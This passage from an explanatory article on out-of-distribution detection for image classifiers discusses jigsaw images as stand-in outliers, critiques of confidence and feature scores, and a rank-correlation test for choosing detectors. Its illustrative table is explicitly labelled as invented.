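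Jigsaws don't fit the model-specific view well, because Burgert and colleagues' networks still recognised most 3 by 3 jigsaws. If "dog" is still the right label for a shuffled dog, a detector should accept most of these images, but the methods that use jigsaws treat every one as an outlier. A developer who wants to flag the classifier's mistakes would be tuning the detector to reject images that the classifier labels correctly.

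### An objection to the scores themselves

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better stand-ins for unknown inputs won't fix the usual detectors. A confidence score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose, and a feature-based score measures how unusual the network's description of an image is. Neither score is the probability that the image came from a different distribution.

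Li and colleagues' simplest example fits Long and colleagues' theory. In a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and lorries, the features of dogs and cats overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The problem shrinks with larger models but doesn't disappear. Even for a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, a linear classifier trained on both familiar images and the actual outliers had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, the hand-checked set of new classes. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is a little strong, since a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

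In another of their experiments, keeping only the feature directions that best separated the familiar images from a particular outlier set improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and nature photographs. Choosing directions with jigsaws could also make detection worse on other kinds of unknown inputs.

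Bayes' rule shows where a detector needs an assumption about the outliers:

$$\frac{p(OOD \mid x)}{p(ID \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid OOD)}{p(x \mid ID)} \cdot \frac{p(OOD)}{p(ID)}$$

The term $p(x \mid OOD)$ is how likely the image $x$ is among the outliers the detector will receive in deployment. Training the detector to separate photographs from jigsaws in effect replaces the distribution of those outliers with the distribution of jigsaws. If a photograph of a horse is almost impossible under the jigsaw distribution, the formula gives no reason to flag it.

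Li and colleagues also measured a side effect of outlier exposure. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with pictures from 597 other classes as outliers. It became better at detecting most sets of new classes, though not handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell by more than 10% on pictures of known classes that came from other collections or were damaged. The training had lowered the network's confidence on a wide range of pictures, including some that it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

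Jigsaw training may not have the same drawback. Qin and colleagues' negative augmentation slightly raised a transformer's accuracy on corrupted photographs. The two experiments used different networks, losses and outliers, so their results don't contradict each other. A developer who trains on jigsaws should still measure both detection and accuracy under changes of style, because accuracy under those changes can fall while ordinary test accuracy stays the same.

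### How to test the substitute

Where real outliers exist, researchers can check whether jigsaws put detectors in roughly the same order as those outliers do. They would run several detectors on jigsaws made from held-out familiar images, run the same detectors on the real outliers, rank them on each and calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of detectors and $d_i$ is the difference between detector $i$'s two ranks. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they have no overall relationship. The five detectors below and their FPR95 figures are invented.

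| Invented detector | Jigsaws | New species | New species at a new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| B | 38 | 40 | 35 |
| C | 45 | 62 | 20 |
| D | 52 | 58 | 25 |
| E | 70 | 80 | 30 |

On jigsaws, the detectors rank A, B, C, D, E from best to worst. On new species, they rank B, A, D, C, E. Four detectors each move one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. At the new site, the order is C, D, E, B, A, the squared differences add up to 32, and $\rho = 1 - 192/120 = -0.6$.

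A report of the correlation should also state how much worse the selected detector is than the best one. Detector A, which is selected using jigsaws, accepts 5 percentage points more of the new species than the best detector does, and 40 points more at the new site. Five detectors are also too few for a firm conclusion, since ranking them at random would give a correlation of 0.8 or more about once in 15 tries.

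Published results that don't involve jigsaws give an idea of what to expect. Noda and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X, which share the same split into known and unknown classes. The same calculation on their nine methods gives 0.62 between ImageNet-X and the satellite images, and −0.43 between ImageNet-X and the wildlife pictures. With only nine methods, either of the last two figures could be due to chance, but neither supports using ImageNet results to choose a detector for a forest.

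A detector's performance on one kind of real outlier doesn't predict its performance on another very well either, even when both come from the same source. Across the 22 detectors in the plankton study, the correlation between AUROC on new plankton and AUROC on bubbles and particles is 0.43. Jigsaws would have to be better predictors than that to be a dependable guide, and being artificial puts them at a disadvantage.

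The test should include rotated or speckled copies of the same images as a control. It should also include known classes from a new camera or site, because a detector can rank first on every set of outliers and still reject too many images that the classifier would label correctly.
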